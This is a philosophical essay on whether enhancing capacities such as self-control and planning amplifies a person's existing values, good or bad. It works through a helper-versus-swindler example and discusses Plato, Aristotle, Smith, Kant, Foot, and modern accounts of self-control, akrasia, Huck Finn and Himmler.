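# Capacity enhancement as amplification of the values an agent already holds

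## Raising a person's capacities while leaving their values alone

Capacity enhancement is any intervention that raises an ability, such as self-control, attention, planning or reasoning, that people use to pursue many kinds of aims. Training and some drugs can do this. Since the late 2000s philosophers have argued about whether raising such abilities makes people behave better, makes them more dangerous, or just makes them more effective at whatever they were already trying to do, good or bad. The last of these views is the amplification claim.

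Suppose Marta wants to help her neighbour, a widower of eighty-four, but often fails. She promises to visit on Sundays but sleeps in, starts his application for a care allowance but misses the deadline, and snaps at him when he tells the same story for the third time. Then training or a pill improves her self-control and planning. Now she visits every Sunday, submits the form on time, and listens when he repeats the story.

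In a second version of the story, the only change is that Marta wants the old man's savings. Before the training, she is a poor swindler for the same reasons she was a poor helper. She skips visits, so he never comes to trust her, and she loses her temper and asks for money far too early. After the training, she visits every Sunday for eight months, puts the bank forms in order, listens patiently and empties the account. The training makes her more reliable and patient in both versions.

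The stories differ in Marta's values, meaning what she ultimately cares about or aims at, whether or not it is good. The swindler therefore has values too. Values are also different from whatever moves a person at a given moment. When the helpful Marta snapped at her neighbour, hurting him was not something she ultimately wanted.

### Capacities and what it means to enhance them

A capacity is useful for many aims. Patience, for example, helps with nearly every project, whereas a bank password helps with only one. *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* describes cognitive ability as what lets people use their other resources to reach personal goals. Cognitive enhancement is the most discussed form of capacity enhancement. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define it as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving the systems, inside or outside the head, that process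 information. These capacities include perception, attention, memory and reasoning, and the definition counts education, caffeine and e-mail as enhancements alongside drugs and implants.

Bostrom and Roache also note that memory tricks can improve performance on one narrow task by more than 1,000%, while drugs typically improve scores on a laboratory test by 10–20%. The drug may still be worth more, because it could help with every task that relies on working memory. They conclude that the broader the capacity, the more good a small improvement can do. A small improvement to a broad capacity can also do more harm, which is why the argument is usually about very general abilities like self-control rather than narrow ones like lock-picking.

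Some writers define enhancement more narrowly. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, uses the term for improvements that go beyond correcting a pathology, so a drug that brings an inattentive person up to average would count as treatment. This distinction matters little to the amplification claim, because a swindler gains ability whether he goes from hopeless to average or from average to excellent.

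Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, describe a "functional-augmentative" approach, on which an intervention enhances a capacity by letting it do more of what it normally does. Their examples from the literature include meditation for attention, atomoxetine for self-control and methylphenidate for planning. They prefer a welfarist definition, on which an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chances of leading a good life in the circumstances. By this definition, giving soldiers propranolol to dull their memories of war can be an enhancement even though it weakens a capacity.

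The welfarist definition seems reasonable for a doctor deciding what to offer a patient. It is the wrong definition for the question about Marta, because it makes benefit to her part of what "enhancement" means and leaves out what happens to the man next door. The amplification claim requires the functional sense, in which her self-control increased in both stories.

### Why learning to swim is not moral enhancement

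Moral enhancement improves a person's moral motives or dispositions, not merely their power to act on them. Persson and Savulescu (2017) illustrate the difference in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*. If you ought to save people from drowning, swimming lessons, rescue equipment, or spectacles that let you read the instructions would make that easier. They argue that none of these is moral enhancement "in any useful sense", because moral enhancement must strengthen your disposition to decide and try to do what you think you ought to do. Swimming lessons only improve your chances of success once you try.

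They also require that you try to do the right thing for its own sake. A heavy fine for walking past a drowning child would lead more people to attempt a rescue, but on this view it would not make any of them morally better.

Taken alone, a test that refers to what people *think* they ought to do has an awkward consequence, because someone who sincerely believes that heretics should burn would pass it by becoming more eager to burn them. Persson and Savulescu respond that moral enhancement consists in strengthening two attitudes, altruism (concern for how things go for others for their own sake) and a sense of justice. They also insist that moral reasoning must accompany the stronger motivation, so that people try to do what they really ought to do.

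Marta's better planning clearly belongs with the swimming lessons. Her self-control is harder to place, because one of its effects was to keep her trying on Sunday mornings, and the test is about trying. Persson and Savulescu say that boosting the related traits of courage, conscientiousness and steadfastness could be moral enhancement "in a wider sense", but only to the extent that it makes people more likely to act on altruism and justice. The same gain in steadfastness would therefore count if Marta wanted to help people but not if she wanted to swindle them, which seems right. It also means that nobody can tell whether the gain is moral without first knowing what she wanted.

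Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, also starts from motives. He holds that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to leave her with morally better motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. A motive is a psychological state or process that will cause a person to act if no other motive opposes it. Because the test is the reasonably expected effect on her motives as a whole, a change can qualify even if it makes one motive worse or the expected improvement doesn't happen. The means can be a drug or ordinary self-education. Douglas's examples are weakening an aversion to certain racial groups and impulses to violent aggression.

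Swimming lessons fail Douglas's test too. But he leaves open what makes a motive good, and he declines to claim that the enhanced person will act more morally. The second reservation matters for Marta. A drug that took away her irritability would arguably remove one bad motive, and her motives taken in sum might be slightly better. But if she was after the savings, she would also be more likely to get them. Improving a person's motives without changing their main aim can therefore work, in practice, like improving their capacities.

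Later definitions are looser. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), a reply to the philosopher John Harris, Douglas counts an intervention as moral enhancement if one can expect it to produce better motives *or behaviour*. He imagines a judge who was raised among racists and whose emotional responses still incline him towards harsher sentences for African-American defendants. The judge could take a drug to reduce this bias. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017) describes the field, very roughly, as the deliberate moral improvement of character, motives or behaviour.

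If the definition of moral enhancement includes better behaviour, moral enhancement becomes hard to distinguish from capacity enhancement. Self-control that gets the helpful Marta to her neighbour's door would count as moral enhancement because it improves her behaviour, even though her motives are unchanged. This usage is acceptable, but it merges the two kinds of enhancement whose relation is in dispute. The narrower definition, based on motives, keeps them separate and is still in use. *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on the design of artificial moral advisors, includes better moral motivation in its minimal conception of moral enhancement.

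### Neutrality, amplification and risk

People who say that self-control "cuts both ways" may mean any of three things. The neutrality claim is that self-control does not favour good aims over bad ones. The amplification claim is that a person who gains more self-control becomes better at pursuing the values she already holds. The risk claim is that raising capacities across a population, without also improving values, increases the total risk of harm.

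An enhancement can be neutral between values without amplifying any of them. Working memory is presumably as useful to a poisoner as to a nurse, but a drug that raises scores on a memory test might not help either of them. Bostrom and Roache find it unclear how far laboratory gains carry over to real tasks, and they note that a drug could improve one capacity without improving academic performance or economic productivity. Enhancing one capacity can also impair another. For example, stimulants that keep people awake prevent the memory consolidation that happens during sleep.

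Amplification could also fail because raising a capacity might change the person's values. A swindler who learns to reason better, for example, may decide to stop swindling. In *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018) say the literature implicitly assumes that "apparently morally neutral" cognitive capacities are separate from moral ones, and *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that Persson and Savulescu's case depends on this assumption.

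The amplification claim could also become true by definition. Bostrom (2008), in *Dignity and Enhancement*, counts an intervention as an enhancement if it makes some part of an organism work better than in a reference state, usually the normal healthy one, or if it adds a new function. He allows "function" to mean either the part's evolutionary role or its contribution to the organism's own goals. On the goal-based reading, a better-functioning capacity is one that serves the person's goals better, so amplification follows more or less automatically. On the evolutionary reading, evidence could show the amplification claim to be false, so it is worth testing against studies of crime or cheating.

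Enhancement can amplify the values people already hold without raising the overall risk of harm. If every resident of a town becomes better at pursuing what they care about, the one arsonist gets better at setting fires, but several hundred other people get better at storing petrol safely, noticing smoke and running the fire brigade. The town may then lose fewer houses to fire than before, even though the arsonist has become more capable. The outcome depends on how many people have bad aims, how much damage one of them can do alone, and how well the others can prevent it.

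Persson and Savulescu are pessimistic about that balance because they hold that it is easier to cause great harm than to confer an equally great benefit. *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (Gordon and Ragonese, 2022) restates the resulting worry that cognitive enhancement would make a morally corrupt minority more effective at developing and deploying nuclear or biological weapons. The worry may be correct, but it depends on premises about weapons and numbers of people that the story of Marta does not support.

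Refuting one of the three claims does not necessarily refute the others. If psychologists showed that self-control helps kind aims more than cruel ones, that would refute neutrality. Amplification would survive, because self-control could still help cruel aims somewhat, and a somewhat better swindler would still be worse for the old man. Risk can also rise when nobody has a bad aim. Persson and Savulescu mention Australian scientists who inadvertently produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every mouse it infected, and who published the work on the internet.

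### Why leave values alone?

Improving a swindler's values could keep enhancement from simply making him a more capable swindler, but somebody would have to decide which values to install. Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, calls an intervention direct if it aims to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks correct. An indirect intervention aims to make people more reliable at reaching the correct ones, without specifying what those are. His main examples of indirect intervention are improving people's logic and reducing their cognitive biases.

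Schaefer's objection to widespread direct enhancement comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Enhancers are fallible, and a programme that spreads their moral views also reduces the dissent through which a society discovers that its moral views are wrong. The problem remains even with uncontroversial targets such as altruism and justice, because the enhancer still has to choose a conception of justice and decide how much altruism morality demands. Schaefer also objects that direct enhancement replaces the person's will with the enhancer's.

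Capacity-only reshaping, which raises people's capacities and deliberately installs no values or moral conclusions, appears to avoid all this. Marta gets the training and decides for herself what to do with her Sundays. Part of the appeal is autonomy. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas feared that genetic programming would commit a child to a specific life-project that someone else had chosen. In *Autonomy and Enhancement*, Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) reply that better reasoning tends to do the reverse. Most leading accounts of autonomy, despite their other disagreements, give reasoning a positive role, so improving it should leave people better able to run their own lives.

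This argument does not extend to every capacity, and the two Marta received, planning and self-control, are among the exceptions. Schaefer and colleagues point out that the mainstream accounts they survey leave out the ability to carry out one's goals, and they set self-control aside as a more controversial route to autonomy.

Schaefer's 2015 paper partly fills the gap by proposing to reduce weakness of will, which is acting against one's own considered judgment about what is best. Someone who believes she should give to charity but never does would become morally better and gain more control over her life. The hard case is Huckleberry Finn, who concludes that he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but cannot bring himself to do it. With a stronger will, he would have sent Jim back into slavery. Schaefer answers that such cases are unusual, and that considered judgments are generally based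 on more considerations than the impulses that override them. He may well be right about the average, but a policy of strengthening everyone's will would also strengthen the will of people like Huck, whose impulses are better than their considered judgments.

Schaefer also concedes that an enhancer cannot be completely neutral, since picking out the processes that lead to better moral conclusions already requires a view about morality. But the more strictly an enhancer stays out of people's aims, the less the enhancer can do about the bad ones. Someone who refuses on principle to ask what Marta wants cannot train the helper and turn the swindler away. An enhancer could raise capacities without installing values or strengthening bad aims only if greater capacity itself weakened bad aims, or if something other than the training held the swindler back.

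## Courage, cleverness and self-command in bad people

Philosophers described people like the swindling Marta long before anyone proposed to train or medicate self-control. In Plato's *Euthydemus* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates asks the young Cleinias when things like wealth, health and beauty benefit their owner. They agree that the owner has to use them rightly, that right use takes knowledge, and that using a thing wrongly does more harm than leaving it alone. Cleinias also agrees that a poor man will do less than a rich one, a weak man less than a strong one, and a coward less than a man who is brave and self-controlled. On this argument, someone with no sense is better off with few advantages, because he will do less, make fewer mistakes and end up less miserable.

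Socrates concludes that these supposed goods are worth nothing in themselves. They are greater evils than their opposites when ignorance guides them, because they serve their bad guide more capably, and greater goods when wisdom guides them. This conclusion combines the neutrality and amplification claims, and Socrates applies both to bravery and self-control.

The step about self-control needs more support, though. Socrates pairs self-control with bravery and contrasts both with cowardice. Brave people probably do attempt more than cowards, but much of self-control consists in not doing things, such as shouting, drinking or spending the rent, so a fool who gains it might well do less than before. Socrates needed to add that self-control also lets people finish long undertakings, including foolish ones.

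In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates extends the reasoning to goods of the soul such as courage, temperance, intelligence and memory. He argues that courage without prudence is only a sort of boldness, and that a man who is bold without sense comes to harm. He infers that virtue must be a kind of wisdom, because virtue always benefits its owner and the other qualities of the soul do so only when wisdom guides them.

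In both dialogues, misguided ability harms the person who has it. Socrates could have told Marta that her training was bad for *her* without mentioning the widower, whereas the modern worry is mainly about harm to him.

Plato's *Republic* comes closer to that worry. Socrates describes a clever rogue who sees how to get what he wants and is "mischievous in proportion to his cleverness". The rogue sees keenly but looks in the wrong direction. If someone had freed him in childhood from the pleasures that weigh him down, he would have used the same ability to see the truth just as keenly. Plato's remedy is therefore to redirect the ability by working on the person's desires, preferably early, which an enhancer who leaves desires alone on principle cannot do.

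Aristotle calls the rogue's skill cleverness, which he defines in the *Nicomachean Ethics* as the ability to do whatever leads to the target we have set ourselves, and to hit it. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, but if the target is bad, it is "mere smartness" in W. D. Ross's translation and "ruthless" in *The Intellectual Virtues*, a more modern translation of the same book. Bad aims need not make anyone worse at working out the means, and Aristotle allows that a bad man may calculate correctly and get exactly what he was after, though what he gets is a great evil for him.

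### Smith's buccaneers and Kant's villain

Adam Smith thought that some kinds of self-control are much easier to misuse than others. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* first appeared in 1759, but Smith added the part on self-command for the final edition of 1790, as AdamSmithWorks notes in *The Importance of Self-Command* (2021). He argues there that people who know the moral rules perfectly may still fail to follow them, because their passions get in the way. Fear and anger are hard to restrain even for a moment. The love of ease, pleasure and applause is easy to resist for a short time but hard to resist over a lifetime.

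Smith says that command of fear and anger always impresses us, but that it can be "excessively dangerous" when something other than justice and benevolence directs it. Brave soldiers can fight for the greatest injustice, and a person who stays good-humoured under provocation may be hiding a settled plan of revenge. His examples of skilled deceivers include Catherine de' Medici, whose skill historians admired. He adds that such deceit flourishes in civil wars, and that it takes real courage because detection usually means death.

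Smith is much less worried about command of the gentler passions. He writes that temperance, decency, modesty and moderation "can seldom be directed to any bad end". If that were right, an enhancer could offer people help with laziness and withhold fearlessness. But Marta is a counterexample. To win the old man's trust, she had to get out of bed on Sundays and put his forms in order, which mostly meant resisting the love of ease. Smith's "seldom" does allow for exceptions, and he associates these virtues with people who lead quiet private lives. Still, the steadiness he connects with industry and frugality is also useful for fraud, embezzlement and slow poisoning.

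In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant begins by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage and persistence are desirable in many ways, but they can become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is not good. He gives self-control, moderation and sober reflection more credit, since they even seem to be part of a person's inner worth, but he holds that they too can become extremely evil without the principles of a good will. A villain's cold-bloodedness makes him far more dangerous and also "immediately more abominable in our eyes".

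The charge that the cool villain is more dangerous concerns consequences, so it depends on circumstances. If the police lock him in a cell, or the bank refuses to release the widower's money, his coolness may do no further damage. The charge that he is more abominable is about his character. The word "immediately" suggests that we condemn him more without first working out what his coolness will lead to. Kant similarly thinks that a good will keeps its full worth, like a jewel, even when it achieves nothing.

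Kant does not explain in this passage why coolness should make a villain worse. A plausible reason is that it removes an excuse. A man who kills in a rage acts on a passion that he may disown an hour later, while a man who kills calmly had every opportunity to stop. If so, the charge applies less clearly to someone whose coolness comes from a pill. Marta wanted the savings just as much before her training, when she was too disorganised to get them. But she now spends eight months of Sundays with the old man, clear-headed and able to reconsider on any of them, and it is hard not to hold it against her that she doesn't. An enhancer might therefore have made her a worse person even if the bank stops the transfer. The argument that enhancement makes the world riskier relies only on the charge that coolness makes a villain more dangerous.

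Smith reports nearly the opposite reaction. He says that when a robber behaves with decency and firmness on the scaffold, we approve of the punishment but regret that someone with such great powers could commit such crimes. Kant could accept this, because composure at one's own execution doesn't help anyone commit a robbery. The buccaneers are harder for Kant to explain, because their endurance directly served their crimes, yet Smith says we read about them with a sort of esteem. Perhaps distance explains the difference, since Smith's readers knew of buccaneers only from history books, and the crew of a captured ship might well have reacted as Kant did.

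Many scholars conclude from the *Groundwork* passage that Kant saw self-control only as a tool for carrying out principles a person has already adopted. In *Kant on self-control*, Vujošević (2024) draws on a wide range of Kant's writings to argue that this is only half of his view, and that people also need self-control when they choose their ends, so that they can resist the temptation to settle for lower standards. This self-control involves the ability to disregard the influence of feelings and impressions by turning one's attention elsewhere. One of Kant's examples is the Roman dictator Sulla, who held firmly to bad principles. Sulla is usually read as having self-control and lacking only good ends, but Vujošević argues that he also lacked a specifically moral form of self-control.

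If Vujošević is right, self-control in Kant's full sense does not serve all aims equally. But Sulla clearly had great self-control of the ordinary kind without the moral kind. Training that helped people direct their attention might improve both kinds, or it might improve only the ordinary kind and produce more people like Sulla. We cannot tell which from Kant's texts.

### Is a murderer's courage a virtue?

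It seems odd to call courage a virtue if it can help a murderer. In the title essay of *Virtues and Vices*, Foot (1978) imagines someone who has to face real danger to commit a sordid murder, either for money or to get rid of an inconvenient person. We hesitate to call this an act of courage, yet the murderer is plainly not a coward. *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, a critical blog post, quotes her explanation that one defect can neutralise another. She borrows Aquinas's example of a blind horse, which is better off slow. In the same way, the victim would have been better off if the murderer had been a coward.

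One response is to say that the man has courage but that it isn't a virtue in him. Foot thinks one crime isn't enough to show this, because the same courage may often enable him to do innocent or even good things for his family and friends.

*Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) reproduces the passage in which Foot gives her own answer, an analogy with words like "poison" and "solvent". Arsenic is a poison because of what it characteristically does, and it remains a poison even when it fails to act as one. Similarly, "courage" names a power to produce good action and good desires. When the murderer turns his courage to a bad end, it is still a virtue but is not operating as one. This would explain why people say that the murder "took courage" but balk at calling it a courageous act.

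A commenter on that post objects that a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause shows courage that *is* operating as a virtue. The commenter argues that we can admire his self-discipline, even if most of us would prefer Nazis to be weak. The blogger replies that Foot need not deny that the Nazi exercises courage. If a trait is a virtue because it tends to produce good action, then his courage is not operating as virtues characteristically do, and anyone who disagrees needs a different account of virtue.

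Foot seems right that courage does not act as a virtue when it serves a murder, but somebody may still die as a result, whereas arsenic does not kill when it fails to act as a poison. Her view also requires that courage usually does good. If it does, courage is not neutral between aims, but it still makes a murderer who needs nerve more likely to succeed.

### Virtues that supply no aims

Other philosophers explain the murderer's courage by dividing the virtues into two kinds. Bernard Williams, whom Chislenko quotes in *Virtues of Willpower*, held that executive virtues "do not themselves yield a characteristic motive". Executive virtues, such as courage, patience and self-control, help people carry out their aims without supplying those aims. Generosity, by contrast, requires wanting others to do well.

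Robert Roberts drew a similar line in 1984 between motivational virtues and "virtues of willpower". Robert Adams adopted the distinction in 2006 but called the second group "structural" virtues, because they concern how a person organises and manages whatever motives she has. West (2016), in *Willpower and the Cultivation of Virtue*, illustrates the difference with someone who enters a burning building to save a child. Her end is to save the child, and her obstacle is her fear. Her action is courageous because she overcomes the fear, and she could overcome the same fear to steal the silver.

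West takes no position on whether a truly courageous person must have good ends. If she must, he says, the good end has to come from one of the motivational virtues rather than from courage itself. He compares the structural virtues to the flying buttresses of a cathedral, which would hold up a den of thieves equally well.

Executive virtues are not quite the same as capacities. Chislenko defines willpower as the ability to resist desires that conflict with one's decisions or current actions, and argues that this ability is not itself a virtue, though a disposition to exercise it can be. West likewise distinguishes between strength of will, skill in managing oneself, and readiness to make the effort. His example is the endurance performer David Blaine, who once stood for thirty-five hours on a narrow pillar more than eighty feet above a New York park, but who sometimes gains fifty pounds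 in three months between stunts. In West's view, Blaine still has his willpower during those months but isn't using it.

People need a motive to use the willpower they have. Someone with a lukewarm interest in crime might leave most of any extra willpower unused, but Marta badly wants the savings and would use all of it. How much a gain in willpower strengthens an aim therefore depends partly on how much the person cares about it, which for fanatics is a great deal.

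Chislenko proposes that there are several virtues of willpower. Besides the disposition to exercise it, he describes volitional modesty, which means not taking on too much strain at once, and volitional confidence, which means not dwelling on the possibility that one's will may fail. He is concerned with burnout and overcommitment, but both of these added virtues would also help a swindler. Modesty would keep her from working on too many victims at once, and confidence would keep her from worrying about whether she could keep up the act.

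### Could practical wisdom serve a bad end?

If we call an ability an executive virtue, we assume that we can describe its excellence without mentioning what the person uses it for. Aristotle rejects this assumption for the most important ability, practical wisdom, which he says requires cleverness but is not the same thing. When people reason about what to do, they start from a premise about what end is best. Only a good person sees this premise correctly, because wickedness distorts our judgment of ends, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. A bad person's accurate calculation does not count as excellent deliberation either, because excellent deliberation means finding the right way to a good end.

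He treats courage and self-control in a similar way. Some people are brave or self-controlled from birth, but these dispositions are harmful without reason, just as a strong body that moves without sight may stumble badly. Virtue in the strict sense includes practical wisdom, and anyone who has practical wisdom has all the other virtues. On this view, known as the unity of the virtues, Foot's murderer is naturally bold but lacks courage in the strict sense.

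There is a serious argument for this view. Marta knows the widower's bank, his habits and all his stories, but she doesn't appreciate that his trust in her is a reason not to rob him. If that reason really exists, she is reasoning poorly on the most important point, and it is a mistake to describe her as an excellent reasoner with bad aims.

An Aristotelian can add that people acquire good judgment and good motives together. Annas (2023) describes a virtue as a disposition to think, reason, feel and act in certain ways, which a person develops through intelligent practice by learning from others who already have it. If practical wisdom develops only as part of such a disposition, making Marta practically wiser would also improve her aims and could not make her a better swindler.

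A sceptic will say that no such reason exists, so Marta has not missed one. If aims are neither correct nor mistaken, she has chosen a different aim, and understanding more need not change it. Aristotelians also have to explain how bad people can be so intelligent, as they often are. Annas addresses this problem by asking whether vice, like virtue, can be compared to a skill.

If Aristotle is right, an enhancer could not make Marta practically wise without making her good, which would mean changing her values. But a drug or a training course might improve her memory, attention, planning or persistence while leaving her values alone. In someone with her aims, these amount to cleverness and natural self-control, and Aristotle himself says that cleverness helps a person reach whatever target they have set. His argument therefore does not protect the widower from these enhancements, and the original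 worry remains whatever we decide to call practical wisdom.

Cleverness might still improve Marta indirectly if people who reason better tend to notice what is wrong with their aims. Aristotle gives little reason to expect this of someone already wicked. In his account, cleverness helps a person reach the target she already has, and her wickedness prevents her from seeing that the target is bad.

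## Whether self-control takes sides among a person's motives

In both versions of her story, Marta wants one thing and fails to get it because she is disorganised and short-tempered. Most people's motives are more mixed. Suppose that after six months of Sundays the swindling Marta has grown fond of the old man, and on some mornings she would rather drink her coffee and leave his bank forms alone. More self-control might help her finish the fraud or give it up. Either could count as pursuing the values she already holds, because her fondness for him may now be one of them. To know what more self-control would do, we also need to know which motive it helps when a person's motives conflict, and philosophers disagree about that.

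### Better judgment or intention

Most philosophers who write about self-control tie it to better judgment, a person's considered view of what is best to do. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, calls this the standard conception. On this conception, self-control brings behaviour into line with the more valuable of two competing motives. Philosophers differ over what makes a motive more valuable. Donald Davidson and Alfred Mele appeal to the person's all-things-considered judgment, while George Ainslie appeals to larger, later rewards. But they all assume that people first rank their options and then use self-control to stick to the one they ranked higher.

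On this view, the opposite of self-control is akrasia (Greek for "lack of mastery"), or acting against one's own judgment, which Schaefer hoped to reduce. In *Self-control and Akrasia*, Tappolet gives the example of Sarah, who judges that she shouldn't have a third chocolate mousse but has it anyway.

Koi defends a "value-deflationist" conception, which leaves the ranking out of the definition. On this view, self-control brings behaviour into line with an intention despite a competing motivation. An intention is a practical commitment to a plan, and people can commit to plans they don't think best. Koi builds on Richard Holton, who argued in 2009 that making a decision and carrying it out are separate processes, and that the ability to stick to a decision works for any decision. Holton also distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will, which he defines as abandoning a resolution without good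 reason. Someone who is convinced by the arguments for vegetarianism but cheerfully eats steak, and has never resolved to stop, is akratic but not weak-willed.

Marta might think the fraud is wrong but decide to go through with it. If she then suppresses her fondness for the old man and gets out the forms, she is exercising self-control according to Koi but not according to the standard conception.

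### Bruce's burglary and Johnny's silence

Mele describes a young man, Bruce, whose friends press him to help them break into a house. Bruce judges that he shouldn't but goes along, perhaps because he wants them to accept him. During the break-in he is frightened and has to steady himself to keep from running away. He appears to be using self-control against his better judgment, which Mele calls errant self-control.

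Koi thinks such cases are common and adds the example of Johnny, an office worker whose boss takes out his bad moods on female employees. Johnny despises this and feels moved to defend his colleagues, but he forces himself to hold back and watches stony-faced. He believes his reasons for keeping quiet are only excuses, and he is disgusted with himself. Koi also describes people who have no ranking to follow. Joanna is furious that her husband has invited his racist cousin for the holidays, and she can't tell whether yelling at him would be worse than letting it pass. She makes herself keep quiet and remains unsure whether that was right.

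Mele tries to fit Bruce into the standard conception by suggesting that he may face a second conflict, between showing fortitude by carrying out his decision and giving in to his fear. If he ranks fortitude higher, his self-control supports one better judgment even though the burglary goes against another. A defender of the standard conception could similarly say that Johnny ranks keeping his composure above an outburst, although this is hard to reconcile with his disgust at himself.

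Koi replies that anyone with enough imagination can redescribe any case, in either direction. A dieter who refuses cake is a textbook example of self-control, but perhaps she values the taste of cake more and diets only because other people have pressured her to be thin. In that case she is a lot like Bruce. To choose between such descriptions, we would have to know what background projects a person has, how she ranks them and whether she is deceiving herself. Koi would rather be able to say whether somebody controlled himself without settling all this.

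Another defence is that people's choices reveal their preferences, so Bruce must have ranked the burglary first. Koi answers that if all behaviour follows people's rankings, following a ranking can't distinguish self-control from other behaviour.

In *What is Self-Control?*, Henden (2008) applies a stricter standard to Mele's burglar, arguing that self-control is control over one's *self* as well as one's actions. He takes the self to consist of the desires and values that a person endorses on reflection and would defend with reasons. The burglar, a frightened youth, acts on a desire that conflicts with what he thinks he has most reason to do, so he controls his action but not himself. Henden suggests that he may be using willpower instead. Henden also thinks that carrying out one's intentions is not enough for self-control, because an intention may come from a desire that one doesn't control.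 A smoker who has decided to quit and then deliberately lights a cigarette controls her movements, but her self-control has still failed.

Henden may well be describing what people mean when they praise someone's self-control, but his distinction does little to protect the homeowner. If Bruce relies on willpower to carry out the burglary, a drug that strengthens willpower makes him a steadier burglar. The distinction would help an enhancer only if there were a way to strengthen willpower just when it supports better judgment. Henden gives little reason to hope for this, since he argues that willpower is essential to one form of self-control proper.

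Koi's self-control does favour better judgment in one respect. Judging an option best gives people some motivation to take it, and they can remind themselves of their reasons when they waver. Bruce has neither advantage, because he thinks the burglary is a bad idea. Errant self-control is therefore harder, other things being equal. A person with an uneasy conscience should get somewhat less out of the same ability than a person with a clear one.

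### The torturer's pity

The standard conception doesn't guarantee that self-control does good, because the better judgment it refers to is the person's own. Bruce happens to think that burglary is wrong, but a burglar who has concluded after careful thought that burglary is his best option uses self-control, on both conceptions, when he steadies his nerves. Kant's cold-blooded villain does too, if he thinks his crimes worthwhile.

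One could define self-control so that only objectively good conduct counts, but few philosophers do. An enhancer who used that definition couldn't tell whether she had improved a client's self-control until she saw what the client did with it. Koi instead says the value of self-control lies in the aims it helps us reach, and compares it to reason, which people use both to resolve international crises and to create them.

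Suppose a torturer pities her victim and makes an effort to suppress that pity so that she can continue. On Koi's conception, this is self-control whatever she thinks of torture, and on the standard conception, it is self-control if she believes the torture is for the best. Either way, the victim would be better off if the torturer had less self-control. She may be no more eager to inflict pain than before, but self-control helps her continue by weakening the pity that might have stopped her.

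One could conclude that she has too much self-control, but this is different from saying that high self-control is bad in itself. People who say that usually have in mind someone grimly rigid, who runs the same distance at the same time every day, plans every evening, hides his feelings and never spends money on a holiday. But self-control consists in getting oneself to act differently from how one would otherwise have acted, and for a person like this the rigid choice is usually the easy one. Compulsiveness or anxiety is therefore a more likely explanation of his behaviour than self-control, which he could use to loosen up by doing things that take him effort, such as ordering an expensive dinner or telling a friend he is grateful.

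Some rigid people did become rigid by practising self-control, for example by training themselves never to show emotion. Even then, much of the trouble comes from the peculiar goal they were pursuing. So extreme self-control need not be a fault unless a person puts it to bad use.

A more interesting complaint is that self-controlled people miss chances to learn that they are wrong. A member of a strict religious sect might give in to temptation, go to a dance and discover that dancing is innocent fun. With perfect self-control she would have stayed at home. This can happen, but her rigid values are at least as much a cause as her self-control. Self-control can also lead to discoveries. A shy man may need it to join a group of mushroom hunters, whose company he turns out to enjoy. And someone who notices that she is fighting her own feelings can learn from them without giving in, by stopping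 to think again. The torturer could do this too, but her self-control doesn't make her do it.

### Huck Finn and Himmler

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) examines conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality. A bad morality is one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of, though the person who holds them is sincere. Sympathy covers every sort of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to bring misfortune on someone. Bennett insists that it is only a feeling, not a judgment about what one ought to do.

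Bennett's first example is Huck, who was also Schaefer's hard case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has never questioned that one person may own another. As he and Jim near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck starts to feel guilty about Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting runaway slaves then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white.

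Bennett points out that all of Huck's *reasons* favour betraying Jim. Huck has only a feeling against it, and he acts on that feeling because he lacks the strength of will to do what he thinks he ought to do.

Bennett's contrasting case is Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had stood among hundreds of corpses and had remained, as he saw it, decent. He later said that they had risked becoming either heartless ruffians or so soft that they suffered nervous breakdowns. On Bennett's reading, Himmler kept his human sympathies but acted on his principles instead, and millions of people died. Bennett counts Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions among the effects of acting against those sympathies.

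Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that Bennett has misread Himmler. Earlier in the speech Bennett discusses, Himmler said that the SS should be decent only to people of their own blood, and that it would be a crime to worry about anyone else. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for his victims. Himmler's stomach pains also began long before the killings, since he was discussing them with his fiancée in 1928.

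Holton's evidence is convincing, and Himmler seems to fit a third possibility that Bennett describes, in which someone has no sympathies that could interfere with his principles. Bennett's example is the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who expected the saints in heaven to rejoice at the torments of the damned. More self-control could not have helped Himmler overcome pity he didn't feel, though it might have made him a more effective administrator. But his remark about nervous breakdowns suggests that some of his men had feelings to overcome, and they are closer to the torturer.

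### Was Huck weak or good?

Bennett holds that Huck does the right thing through weakness. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder gave a more flattering account in 1999. They call Huck's behaviour inverse akrasia, because he acts against his judgment but does better than if he had followed it. They also think he deserves credit, because he acts for good moral reasons without realising that they are moral reasons, which shows him to be "a boy with his heart in the right place". In their later book, *In Praise of Desire* (2014), they hold that Huck's conduct displays good will. Koi's *Review of In Praise of Desire* explains that, in their view, being moral consists in acting on what one intrinsically desires, provided that one desires the right things.

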